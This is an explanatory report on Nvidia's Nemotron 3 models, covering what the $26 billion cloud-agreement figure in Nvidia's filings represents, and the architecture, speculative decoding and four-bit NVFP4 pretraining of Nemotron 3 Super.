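The scores reported in *Nemotron 3 Nano* contradict its claim that the model surpasses both rivals in every category. Nano's strongest result is in repairing software, an agent task, and its weakest are in reasoning over long texts and in languages. Its low score on AA-LCR, the long-text reasoning test, resembles the 2024 hybrid's trouble with multiple documents, but the hybrid design is not necessarily the cause, since GPT-OSS-20B has no Mamba layers and scored even lower. Nvidia also gives two different RULER scores for Nano's base model at 128,000 tokens, 82.9 in one document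 and 74.5 in another.

The speed advantage is clearer. On one H200 chip, with inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 16,000, Nano produced 3.3 times as many tokens per second as Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.2 times as many as GPT-OSS-20B. This time Nvidia tried two inference programs for each model and used the faster one.

Nvidia promised to release two larger models in the following months. Super was for groups of cooperating agents and high-volume work such as IT support tickets, and Ultra was for the most difficult reasoning. Both would keep the hybrid design and add LatentMoE, a new kind of mixture of experts. They would also use multi-token prediction to generate text faster and be trained in a four-bit number format.

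## What the $26 billion figure covers

The $26 billion is most likely the value of Nvidia's contracts, as of October 2025, to rent computing capacity from cloud providers. Nvidia uses that capacity to develop open models, but also to design chips, write driving software and serve paying customers. It has not published how much goes to each.

WIRED described the $26 billion as planned spending on open-weight models but did not say which line of the 2025 filing the figure came from. The link to the cloud contracts is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one.

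### The line in Nvidia's accounts

On 19 November 2025 Nvidia reported its results for the quarter that ended on 26 October. In the company's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, chief financial officer Colette Kress wrote that multi-year cloud service agreements had reached $26.0 billion, up from $12.6 billion three months earlier. She wrote that the agreements were for research and development and for DGX Cloud, a service through which Nvidia sells AI computing to other companies.

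In its quarterly report for the same period, Nvidia said when it expected to pay. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2027 covers most of calendar year 2026.

| Fiscal year | Approximate dates | Payments due | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, last quarter | November 2025 to January 2026 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2027 | February 2026 to January 2027 | $6 billion | $7 billion |
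| 2028 | February 2027 to January 2028 | $6 billion | $13 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 to January 2029 | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| 2030 | February 2029 to January 2030 | $4 billion | $22 billion |
| 2031 and later | From February 2030 | $4 billion | $26 billion |

The amount and the year of the filing match WIRED's report, and the period roughly matches. Payments through the end of fiscal 2031, in January 2031, would span five and a quarter years. But Nvidia groups fiscal 2031 with all later years, so some of the last $4 billion may be due after that January.

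None of the other commitments in the quarterly report is close to $26 billion. Nvidia had committed $50.3 billion to manufacturing and supplies, $6.5 billion to investments in other companies and $2.1 billion to everything else. It had also spent $26.2 billion buying back its own shares in the first nine months of fiscal 2025, but that is unrelated to future spending on AI.

Elsewhere in the same report, Nvidia warns investors that open models could reduce demand for its products if developers run the models on competitors' hardware. It does not connect that warning to the cloud agreements or say that the purpose of the agreements is open models.

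### How a cloud service agreement works

A cloud provider fills a data centre with chips and rents out the capacity. Under a multi-year agreement, Nvidia reserves some of that capacity and pays for it over time. Nvidia rents chips, even though it designs them, because they also need a building, electricity, cooling and staff, which cloud providers already have. Nvidia owns relatively little of this itself. In October 2025 its accounts valued all its property and equipment at $9.8 billion, a little over a third of the value of the cloud agreements.

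Some of the rent may return to Nvidia, because the providers buy its chips. Suppose a provider spends $40 of every $100 in rent on Nvidia hardware. At Nvidia's gross margin that quarter, about 73%, Nvidia would make roughly $29 on the sale, reducing its net cost for the computing to about $71. This saving depends on the rental leading to an extra sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the November 2025 results that cloud chips were sold out. If so, the provider could probably have rented the same hardware to someone else, and Nvidia would have made the sale anyway.

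Through DGX Cloud, Nvidia rents computing capacity from a provider and sells access to its own customers, together with its software. If a drug company used the service to train a model on its laboratory data, Nvidia would pay the provider and bill the drug company. The drug company would own the model and have no obligation to publish it. Any part of the $26 billion spent this way is a cost of running a commercial service, and customers' payments cover at least some of it.

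Nvidia could also end up paying less than $26 billion because, according to the quarterly report, the providers may cut, cancel or resell some of the capacity. Nvidia did not say how much of the total this applies to.

### Why a commitment differs from a budget

A budget is what a company plans to spend on some purpose, whereas a commitment is money it has already contracted to pay, and one contract can serve many purposes.

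For example, a company's open-model team might plan to spend $10 million on a model over two years, half on computing and half on salaries and data. So far it has signed one $3 million cloud contract, and it shares the capacity equally with a chip-design team. The company would report a $3 million commitment, which is twice the open-model team's share of the contract but less than a third of that team's total budget.

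Nvidia's $26 billion likewise includes computing for other purposes and leaves out some costs of open models. It excludes the Nemotron team's salaries, the computers Nvidia owns and the data centres it leases directly. In October 2025 the company expected to take on another $7.5 billion in lease obligations by fiscal 2030, mostly for data centres. Nvidia could therefore spend more or less than $26 billion on open models without contradicting its filings, but less is much more likely because many other projects use the same capacity.

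A company's commitments also change for reasons that have little to do with its plans. They fall when it pays a bill and rise when it signs a contract. Nvidia's cloud commitments more than doubled between July and October 2025, which would be unusual for a five-year budget.

The industry analyst Peddie reported in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* that the total was $29 billion by 26 July 2026, a net increase of $3 billion. If Nvidia kept to the published schedule of payments for capacity, it paid $1 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2026 and about $3 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. That would have left $22 billion of the original commitments, so Nvidia would have needed about $7 billion in new ones to reach $29 billion.

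Nvidia's commitments to suppliers grew far more over the same nine months, from $50.3 billion to $279 billion. Kress attributed the latest increase mainly to purchases of memory. The cloud agreements went from about half the size of the supply commitments to about a tenth. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, November 2026) put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Much of that money is for components of products that Nvidia will sell, so the total does not indicate how much it will spend on open models.

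### What Nvidia uses the computing for

Kress, who has since also become interim chief executive, gave a more detailed account with the August 2026 results. In remarks that Peddie quotes, she said that the cloud agreements and data centre leases provide the infrastructure for Nvidia's research and development. She listed the following uses:

- engineering, designing and testing chips, networking products and complete systems
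- developing open models, including Nemotron, Cosmos (for machines that act in the physical world) and GR00T (for humanoid robots)
- developing software for self-driving vehicles

Open models are therefore one of several uses, and Nemotron is one of three open-model families that Kress named. She did not mention DGX Cloud in this passage, perhaps because Nvidia is now using more of the capacity itself, or because she was talking about research.

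Her list also includes leases, which are separate from the $29 billion in cloud agreements. Some of the future leases run for up to 20 years, and the last begin in fiscal 2033. Nvidia does not intend to use every data centre it leases and expects to pass some leases on to other companies.

The categories overlap, which makes it harder to work out a share for open models. In the same quarter, Nvidia (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Super, which it describes as an open model for developing self-driving vehicles. The cost of training it could count as spending on driving software or on open models. Similarly, when Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super with four-bit arithmetic, it both produced a model and tested a number format that its chips support. Even someone with access to Nvidia's internal accounts would need a rule for dividing such costs.

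The public figures therefore don't establish what share of the $26 billion in capacity open models use. A quarter would be $6.5 billion, or $1.3 billion a year over five years, and half would be $13 billion, or $2.6 billion a year. Both shares are consistent with what Nvidia has disclosed, and so are much smaller ones.

### How much the executives' confirmation adds

Executives may know of plans that do not appear in the accounts, so their confirmation to WIRED deserves some weight. But they may have confirmed only that Nvidia will spend billions of dollars on open models and that the $26 billion in cloud agreements will support this work, not that the whole amount is for open models. The Decoder reports only that executives confirmed "the plans", which could mean either.

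The filings are more precise about what the money is for, and Nvidia has good reason to word them carefully because US law penalises companies for misleading investors. Kress's commentary and the quarterly report both list research and development and DGX Cloud as the purposes. Five months after WIRED's story, Kress still described the agreements as supporting Nvidia's research in general, although the company could easily have called them an investment in open models.

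WIRED attributed its $26 billion figure to a filing, and the cloud agreements explain that figure. Nvidia could also have an internal five-year plan for open models with the same total, but that would be a coincidence. The interviews are good evidence that Nvidia intends to spend heavily on open models, but weak evidence that it will spend $26 billion.

### The figure beside Nvidia's research spending

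Spread evenly over five years, the $26 billion in cloud agreements would come to $5.2 billion a year. That is about 28% of what Nvidia spent on research and development in fiscal 2026, which was about $18.5 billion.

The 28% figure is only a rough guide. It is too high because it includes capacity that Nvidia resells through DGX Cloud, which is not a research cost. But more than a quarter of Nvidia's research spending in those nine months was stock-based pay, which uses no cash. Without it, the annual cloud payments would equal nearly 40% of research spending.

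In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's research spending on computing and infrastructure was 83% higher than a year earlier, while its research spending on pay and benefits was 27% higher. Total research spending has since kept rising and reached $13.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. If the second half matches the first, the $6 billion in cloud payments originally due in fiscal 2027 would equal about 22% of the year's research spending.

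Nvidia can easily afford these sums. Its fiscal 2026 revenue was $215.9 billion (Nvidia, 2026), so $5.2 billion would have been 2.4% of it. In the quarter to October 2026, it took in $115.8 billion, or about $26 billion every three weeks.

For an AI developer, however, $5.2 billion a year buys a lot of computing. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that would be enough to rent about 200,000 chips running day and night, which could pretrain a leading model. A tenth of that would be about 20,000 chips, nearly 20 times as many as Nvidia used to train its Nemotron-3 base model in 2023.

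## The architecture of Nemotron 3 Super

Nemotron 3 Super has the same hybrid design as Nemotron 3 Nano, but adds LatentMoE and multi-token prediction, the two features Nvidia had promised for its larger models. Nvidia gives the model's main dimensions in its technical report.

| Dimension | Value |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 120.6 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 12.7 billion |
| Layers | 88 (40 Mamba-2, 40 LatentMoE, 8 attention) |
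| Numbers representing each token | 4,096 |
| Experts per LatentMoE layer | 512, of which 22 are active, plus one shared expert that processes every token |
| Longest text | 1 million tokens |

The Decoder reported a different total, 128 billion parameters, which does not fit the number of weights in the experts, as a calculation below shows.

### One token's path through the layers

Suppose an agent is reading a server's log and the next token is "timeout". The model looks up the token in a table and retrieves the 4,096 numbers that represent it. The token then passes through the model's 88 layers one after another, and each layer adds its result to those numbers.

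Layer 1 is a Mamba-2 layer, which updates its fixed-size summary of the log and reads from it. Layer 2 is a LatentMoE layer, whose router sends the token to 22 experts. The two types alternate until layer 8, the first attention layer, which can retrieve the exact value of a setting that appeared 50,000 tokens earlier.

*Nemotron 3*, a set of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, lists the full sequence of layers from Nvidia's configuration file. The attention layers are 8, 17, 26, 37, 48, 59, 70 and 79, spaced slightly further apart in the middle of the model. Each comes directly after a Mamba-2 layer and before a LatentMoE layer. After layer 88, the output layer turns the 4,096 numbers into a probability for every possible next token.

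Super has five Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, while the smaller Nemotron-H has six. Five is within the range that *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* recommends.

### Five principles behind LatentMoE

In a standard mixture of experts, each expert receives all the numbers that represent a token. In LatentMoE, the layer first compresses the token to a quarter of its width, and the experts work on the compressed version. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) derives this design from five principles. It uses d for the width of a token, m for the number of units inside an expert, N for the number of experts and K for the number active per token.

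1. When a system serves few users and has to answer quickly, it spends most of its time reading expert weights from memory. Each table of weights in an expert has d × m entries, so d or m has to shrink.
2. When a system serves many users, it spends most of its time sending tokens between chips. The traffic is proportional to d × K, so d or K has to shrink.
3. The quality of the model depends on K × m, the number of units that process each token. K and m should therefore not shrink.
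4. There is a minimum d for each task, below which the compressed token loses information the task requires.
5. Increasing both N and K improves quality, because the router can choose from many more combinations of experts.

The first two principles come from calculations for Qwen3-235B-A22B, an Alibaba model with 128 experts per layer, running on Nvidia's GB200 chips. A GB200 can do 1,250 four-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Each expert would need about 1,400 tokens at once to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy, but a system that has to answer quickly typically has only a few hundred per expert.

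Traffic between chips arises because the experts are spread across them. With 64 chips, each holds two of the 128 experts in a layer, so most tokens have to travel to other chips and back. Elango and colleagues calculate that this travel takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. But they count only one table of weights per expert, and Qwen's experts have three. Counting all of them reduces the ratio to about three, so traffic is still the bottleneck.

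The third principle relies on a theorem that the error of a network with a single hidden layer shrinks as the number of units grows. For a model with dozens of layers, the theorem serves as a rule of thumb rather than a proof.

The first three principles leave only d to reduce. LatentMoE compresses each token from width d to a smaller width ℓ, which cuts each expert's weights and traffic by a factor of d/ℓ. The model can then have d/ℓ times as many experts and activate d/ℓ times as many per token, while total expert weights and traffic stay about the same. The layer combines the experts' outputs and expands the result back to width d.

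The fourth principle limits how far tokens can be compressed, and Elango and colleagues found the limit by experiment. In a 16-billion-parameter model, quality held at up to fourfold compression when they also added experts, but fell significantly when they didn't.

### The weights in one layer

Super compresses tokens from d = 4,096 to ℓ = 1,024, a factor of four. Each expert has m = 2,688 units and two tables of weights, one leading into those units and one leading out. Without compression, an expert would have

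2 × 4,096 × 2,688 = 22.0 million weights

With compression, it has

2 × 1,024 × 2,688 = 5.5 million weights

A layer could therefore hold either 128 uncompressed experts or 512 compressed ones with the same 2.82 billion weights. The 22 active experts account for 121 million of those weights.

Quadrupling the 6 active experts of a standard design would give 24, but Nemotron 3 Super uses 22. Compressing and expanding each token takes another 8.4 million weights, and with two fewer experts the active total stays just below that of the standard design (130 million against 132 million). Traffic is also slightly lower, because sending a token to 22 experts at the compressed width means sending 22,528 numbers, compared with 24,576 for 6 experts at full width.

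In exchange, 3.7 times as many experts process each token. The number of possible combinations of experts grows from about 5 billion to about 2 × 10³⁸, but most of those combinations will never occur, so the larger number is a poor guide to how much better the model should be.

The calculation also helps check the model's total size. The 512 experts in each of the 40 layers have 112.7 billion weights altogether. Nvidia puts the whole model at 120.6 billion, so the other parts have 7.9 billion. Those parts run for every token, so adding their weights to the 4.8 billion active expert weights gives 12.7 billion active parameters, which matches Nvidia's figure. If the model had 128 billion parameters, the same sum would give about 20 billion.

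Nvidia compresses only the input to the 512 experts. The router and the shared expert contribute little to either bottleneck, so they use all 4,096 numbers.

The router also has to spread tokens across the experts. If it sent most of them to a few experts, the others would get little training and the chips holding them would sit idle. *Stage 0*, NVIDIA's guide to repeating the pretraining, describes two remedies. The training software slightly adjusts each expert's score, lowering it for overused experts and raising it for underused ones. It also adds a small penalty for uneven use to the error that training reduces.

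### LatentMoE against a standard mixture of experts

Elango and colleagues trained three hybrid models on the same trillion tokens with identical settings. The first was the standard 72.6-billion-parameter model used as an example at the start of this report. The second used LatentMoE with 22 active experts, and the third was a LatentMoE version with 6 active experts that needs less compute.

| | Standard | LatentMoE | Cheaper LatentMoE |
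|---|---|---|---|
| Active experts | 6 of 128 | 22 of 512 | 6 of 512 |
| Active parameters | 8.09 billion | 8.02 billion | 5.91 billion |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 48.3 | 52.9 | 51.3 |
| MMLU | 70.1 | 72.1 | 71.3 |
| Programming | 52.0 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| Mathematics | 78.3 | 80.2 | 77.0 |
| Common sense | 81.7 | 82.1 | 80.8 |

LatentMoE did better in every row, though by only 0.4 points on common sense. The version with 27% fewer active parameters than the standard model beat it in three rows. Results were similar for a pair of Transformers with about 95 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, where LatentMoE gained 5.7 points on MMLU-Pro but only 0.5 in mathematics.

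Nvidia ran these experiments itself, but they are good evidence for Super's design. The LatentMoE layers in the hybrid test have the same token width, expert size and number of experts as Super's, though Super has 40 of these layers and the test model has 24. The researchers also chose the training settings for the standard model, which if anything put LatentMoE at a disadvantage. The main uncertainty is training length, because Nvidia trained Super on 25 times as many tokens. The lead of Nvidia's early hybrids over Transformers nearly disappeared with longer training, and LatentMoE's lead could too.

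The claim that LatentMoE requires no more resources to run is only approximately true. The researchers measured the speed of the standard and the 22-expert hybrids on two H100 chips.

| Simultaneous requests | LatentMoE (tokens per second per chip) | Standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181.6 | 206.6 | −12% |
| 4 | 528.5 | 509.8 | +4% |
| 16 | 1,130.8 | 1,204.6 | −6% |
| 64 | 1,569.6 | 1,549.3 | +1% |
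| 128 | 1,625.8 | 1,725.9 | −6% |

LatentMoE was slowest relative to the standard model when serving a single request, although answering a few users quickly was one of the two uses it was designed for. Elango and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap, since current software handles LatentMoE's smaller weight matrices less efficiently.

They also estimate that a standard model with a trillion parameters would need another 350 billion to match the accuracy of the LatentMoE version, and that the enlarged model would run 1.24 to 3.46 times slower. These estimates are weaker evidence than the results from the trained models, because the speeds come from a simulator that Nvidia has not published and the 350 billion figure is extrapolated from MMLU scores of much smaller dense models.

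### Memory at a million tokens

LatentMoE does not affect the memory needed for long texts, which depends on the other two types of layer. Each attention layer in Super runs 32 queries per token, but it stores only 2 keys and 2 values of 128 numbers each, so 16 queries share each key and value. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes, one layer's cache grows by

2 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 1,024 bytes per token

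At a million tokens, that is about 1 GB per layer, or 8.2 GB for all eight.

A Mamba-2 layer in Super has 128 heads, each of which runs 64 of the state calculations described earlier, and each calculation keeps 128 numbers. The state therefore takes up

128 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes = 2.1 million bytes

Together, the 40 layers need 84 MB at any context length, about a hundredth of the attention cache at a million tokens. If they were attention layers like the other eight, the total cache at that length would be 49 GB instead of 8.3 GB.

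The memory advantage depends on the length of the text. One Mamba-2 state uses as much memory as one attention layer's cache for 2,048 tokens, so in a short chat the Mamba-2 layers need more memory than attention would. Lockwood's notes estimate that Super needs less memory for a conversation than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B once the text exceeds about 5,800 tokens. An agent that reads a few source files will soon exceed that length.

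Nvidia stores the attention cache with 8 bits per number, which halves it to 4.1 GB at a million tokens. The Mamba-2 state is harder to compress because each new state is calculated from the last, so rounding errors carry forward. It therefore uses 32 bits per number by default, or 168 MB in all.

Nvidia measured the effect on an early version of Super. When it simply rounded the state to 16 bits, accuracy on a programming test hardly changed, but the average answer grew by 37%, from about 21,800 tokens to 29,800.

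Ordinary rounding caused the problem because it always moves a given number in the same direction, so the errors can build up from one token to the next. Nvidia replaced it with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. If only whole numbers were available, 2.3 would become 2 in 70% of cases and 3 in 30%, so the average would still be 2.3. Answers returned to their original length, and Nvidia adopted the method for the compressed versions of Super, which store the state in 16 bits.

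### Multi-token prediction

Super has an output layer that predicts the next token and a small prediction head that predicts tokens further ahead. Training adjusts both the main model and the head to improve the head's predictions, but errors in those predictions count only 0.3 times as much as errors in predicting the next token.

One purpose of multi-token prediction is to improve the main model. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, Nvidia compared two Transformers with 8 billion active parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The one with multi-token prediction scored higher on all seven tests, by an average of 1.6 points. Nvidia suggests that predicting several tokens encourages a model to plan ahead, but the comparison doesn't show why the scores were higher.

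The other purpose is to write faster, through a method called speculative decoding. Suppose the text so far is "The server crashed because it had":

1. The prediction head drafts the next four tokens, "run out of disk". This is quick because the head is much smaller than the main model.
2. The main model reads all four in a single pass and calculates what it would have written at each point.
3. The software keeps the draft up to the first disagreement. If the main model would have written "memory" instead of "disk", the software keeps "run out of" and adds "memory".

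The main model has produced four tokens in one pass instead of four passes. If the whole draft had matched its own choices, it would have added a fifth token. Drafting does not reduce quality, because the main model checks every token. When the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a correction called rejection sampling preserves those probabilities exactly.

With few users, checking four tokens takes less time than writing four because the chip reads the weights once instead of four times. The saving is smaller in a mixture of experts, because the drafted tokens may go to different experts and the chip has to read each expert's weights. But a mixture of experts does little arithmetic for the number of weights it reads. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi et al., 2026) explains that it can therefore benefit from drafting even with many simultaneous users, when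 a dense model may have no spare computing capacity.

Many earlier models have a separate head for each position ahead, so a model with two heads can draft only two tokens. Software can reuse one head by feeding its output back into it, but the head was trained on the main model's internal numbers, not its own less accurate ones, so its drafts get worse as they get longer.

Super has two prediction layers that share the same weights. Training them to predict tokens at different distances ahead produces a single head that works better on its own output, and the software can apply it any number of times. Reinforcement learning later changed the main model's output, so Nvidia finished by retraining only the head to match the new output.

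### The SPEED-Bench test

Nvidia tested the drafts on SPEED-Bench, a set of 880 prompts in 11 categories. Abramovich and colleagues at Nvidia chose the prompts to be as different from one another as possible, because predictable text makes drafting look better than it is.

The main measure is the average number of tokens gained each time the main model checks a draft. It includes the token that the main model adds, so a model whose drafts were always wrong would score 1. If the main model accepted the first drafted token 80% of the time, the second 70% of the time when the first was right, and the third 60% of the time when both were right, the score would be

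1 + 0.8 + (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 2.7

With drafts of seven tokens, Super averaged 3.45, meaning the main model accepted about two and a half of the seven. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.70, and Qwen3-Next, an Alibaba model that also has built-in multi-token prediction, averaged 3.33. The table gives some of the results.

| Category | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3-Next | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
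| Programming | 3.78 | 4.32 | 2.99 |
| Mathematics | 3.73 | 3.89 | 2.98 |
| Science and engineering | 3.30 | 3.37 | 2.79 |
| Many languages | 4.05 | 3.97 | 2.83 |
| Summarising | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| Role-play | 2.82 | 2.17 | 2.19 |
| Average of all 11 categories | 3.45 | 3.33 | 2.70 |

Qwen3-Next did better in programming, mathematics, and science and engineering, while Super did better in the other eight categories. Super's small average lead therefore depends on how the categories are weighted. For a coding agent, Qwen3-Next's drafts would save more passes. Super's clearest lead is in role-play, where the next word is harder to guess.

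These scores measure how well each head predicts its own main model, not how good or fast the models are. Super's score of 3.45 does not make it 3.45 times as fast, because drafting and checking take time. In another test by Abramovich and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.55 tokens per check with three-token drafts and 32 simultaneous requests, but it wrote only 1.45 times as fast as without drafting because each step took about 1.8 times as long.

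The best draft length depends on how busy the system is. Abramovich and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B benefited from three-token drafts when it had few requests, but that single-token drafts were better under heavy load. Nvidia's speed test of Super, on one of its B300 chips, used drafts of one and three tokens rather than seven. With three-token drafts, the chip produced more text in total than it could without drafting, at the same speed for each user.

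## Pretraining on 25 trillion tokens in four-bit arithmetic

Pretraining Nemotron 3 Super took roughly 1.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, according to a common rule of thumb. The model performs about two operations per active parameter to predict a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With 12.7 billion active parameters and 25 trillion tokens, that makes

6 × 12.7 × 10⁹ × 25 × 10¹² = 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

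The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as attention's comparisons between tokens. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, a 2025 Nvidia paper, estimates that training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of times 10²⁴ operations, so Super needed at most about a fifth as many as a frontier model.

Assuming each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run would take about 530,000 chip-hours, or 11 days on 2,000 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $1.6 million. Trial runs, data generation and post-training cost extra, but even at ten times the price, one pretraining run would use less than 0.1% of the $26 billion in cloud agreements.

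Super is the first Nemotron 3 model that Nvidia pretrained mostly in NVFP4, its four-bit number format. Nvidia's GB200 chips can multiply four-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit numbers and twice as fast as eight-bit ones.

### Rounding a block of numbers

An NVFP4 value can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To represent other sizes, each block of 16 neighbouring values shares a scale, which the software chooses so that the value largest in magnitude becomes 6 or −6. The scale takes eight bits, so each value takes 4.5 bits on average.

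Here is the calculation for a block shortened to four values. The largest is 1.2, so the scale is 1.2 / 6 = 0.2.

| Original value | Divided by 0.2 | Nearest NVFP4 value | Multiplied by 0.2 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 6.0 | 6 | 1.20 |
| −0.54 | −2.7 | −3 | −0.60 |
| 0.33 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding preserves the largest value exactly but turns the smallest into zero. If the first value had been 10, the scale would have been 1.67, and 0.33 would have been rounded to zero too. An unusually large value, called an outlier, can therefore make the rest of its block less accurate.

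The scales also have to fit their own format, which only goes up to 448, so the software applies a second, global scale to the whole table of numbers. If the largest number in the table is 11.2, the software multiplies every block's scale by 6 × 448 / 11.2 = 240. The scale of the block containing 11.2 becomes 448, and the example block's scale becomes 48. The software stores the global factor once, in 32 bits, and undoes it after the multiplication.

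An older four-bit format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 values and allows only powers of two as scales. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each format. The loss, which measures the error in predicting the next token, was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with 16-bit numbers, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model.

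### How Nvidia limits the errors

During training, the chip does three large multiplications for each table of weights. The first multiplies the layer's inputs by the weights to produce the layer's output. The second and third work backwards from the prediction error to produce gradients, numbers that indicate how that error would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. The training algorithm uses the weight gradients to adjust the weights.

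Only the inputs to these multiplications have four bits. The chip adds up the results in higher precision. The software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights because most adjustments are far too small to change a four-bit number.

The backward pass reads a table of weights by column instead of by row. If blocks followed the rows in one pass and the columns in the other, the same weight could round to two different values, and the gradients would be computed for a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass. Nvidia therefore gives each square of 16 × 16 weights a single scale, so that each weight rounds to the same value in both passes.

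For gradients, Nvidia uses stochastic rounding, the random method it also uses to compress Super's Mamba-2 state. Ordinary rounding would turn a gradient as small as the 0.04 in the example block into 0 every time, while stochastic rounding preserves its value on average. But each result is less accurate. When Nvidia used the method on weights or on the values passing between layers, a small test model's training diverged, meaning its loss began to rise.

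To deal with outliers, Nvidia uses a Hadamard transform, which replaces the numbers in a group with sums and differences of the whole group. For four numbers a, b, c and d, the results are

- (a + b + c + d) / 2
- (a − b + c − d) / 2
- (a + b − c − d) / 2
- (a − b − c + d) / 2

The group (12, 1, 0, −1) becomes (6, 6, 7, 5). No number is now much larger than the others, so the block can use a smaller scale with finer steps. Transforming both inputs to a multiplication in this way leaves the product unchanged, apart from rounding. Nvidia transforms numbers in groups of 16. It first flips some signs at random, because certain regular patterns would otherwise produce new outliers.

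*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that the transform also reduces the random variation that stochastic rounding adds, because it spreads gradients more evenly.

Nvidia applies the transform only when calculating weight gradients, because it made a small model worse when used in the other two multiplications. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Ant Group offer an explanation in *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*. The gaps between NVFP4's values widen as the values grow, so everything from 1.75 to 2.5 becomes 2, although the middle of that range is 2.125. Numbers therefore shrink slightly on average, and the transform moves more of them into the ranges where this happens. The shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. The researchers recommend evenly spaced values and want future chips to support them for training.

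### Layers that stay in higher precision

Nvidia kept several parts of Super out of NVFP4.

| Part | Precision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15% of the network | 16 bits | Keeps training stable |
| Compression and expansion in LatentMoE layers | 16 bits | Adds almost no training time |
| Multi-token prediction layers | 16 bits | Preserves the ability to draft several tokens |
| Projections in attention layers, including those for queries, keys and values | 16 bits | Protects the few attention layers |
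| Output of Mamba-2 layers | 8 bits | Too many values would become zero |
| Table that turns tokens into numbers | 16 bits | Numerical stability |

For the Mamba-2 outputs, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports that four-bit rounding turned up to 40% of the values in Nano into zeros.

The last layers are the most important exception. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined Nvidia's method with newer techniques that reduce rounding errors, but an 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used four bits. So "four-bit training" means using four-bit arithmetic for most of the large multiplications. Using it in every layer has so far not worked at this scale.

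### Zeros in the gradients

During training, Nvidia noticed that more and more of Super's weight gradients were exactly zero, meaning that the current batch of text provided no signal for adjusting those weights. By the end, 7% of the model's parameters, or about 8.4 billion, had zero gradients.

To find the cause, Nvidia trained two copies of Nemotron 3 Nano on a trillion tokens each, one in NVFP4 and one in 16 bits. The NVFP4 copy had about three times as many zeros. When Nvidia switched a partly trained NVFP4 copy to 16 bits, the number of zeros fell to the level of the 16-bit copy.

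The zeros come mostly from units inside the experts whose weights have shrunk almost to nothing. When such a unit shares a block with much larger weights, its own weights round to zero, like the 0.04 in the example. The square blocks that keep the two passes consistent make this more likely, because they span several units.

In the same places, the 16-bit model had many gradients below 10⁻¹², too small to have changed the weights much. With more training, it also developed as many zeros as the NVFP4 copy had after a trillion tokens. Nvidia's report says this happened at 10 trillion tokens in the text but at 25 trillion in a caption. Four-bit training seems to speed up a process that also occurs in 16 bits. The experiment does not show whether the fading units would have learned something useful if they had lasted longer.

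### What four-bit training costs in quality

Nvidia also tested whether more precise numbers would improve Super late in training. It switched the model to eight-bit numbers at 19 trillion tokens and continued to 20.6 trillion. The loss improved, but no benchmark score showed a lasting gain, so Nvidia discarded this version and finished the run in NVFP4.

The result suggests that switching at that point was not worth the extra computing. It is weaker evidence of how much four-bit training degraded the model overall, because both versions had spent their first 19 trillion tokens in NVFP4. The test also ended soon after the final phase of training began at 20 trillion tokens. In that phase, Nvidia gradually reduced the size of each adjustment to the weights. In an earlier 12-billion-parameter model, the gap between four-bit and eight-bit training widened during this phase, from under 1% to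 slightly over 1.5%.

Nvidia reports no 16-bit version of Super, so the best evidence comes from other models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a check on the larger Ultra model, which Nvidia trained with the same method. At three points, Nvidia switched a copy to 16 bits for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. Three other tests come from outside Nvidia: *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026), *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) and the one by Zhao and colleagues. Their methods differ from Nvidia's, and *Practical FP4 Training* uses MXFP4.

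| Source | Model | Extra loss compared with 16-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 8 billion active parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Under 0.6% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 55 billion active parameters, short 16-bit branches | Under 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa and colleagues | Nemotron 3 Nano, 1 trillion tokens, improved method | Just under 0.81% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 124 billion total parameters, uneven values as in NVFP4 | 1.73% |
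| Zhao and colleagues | The same model, evenly spaced values | 1.39% |
| *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* | 16 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 0.61% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion parameters, 64 billion tokens | 0.84% |

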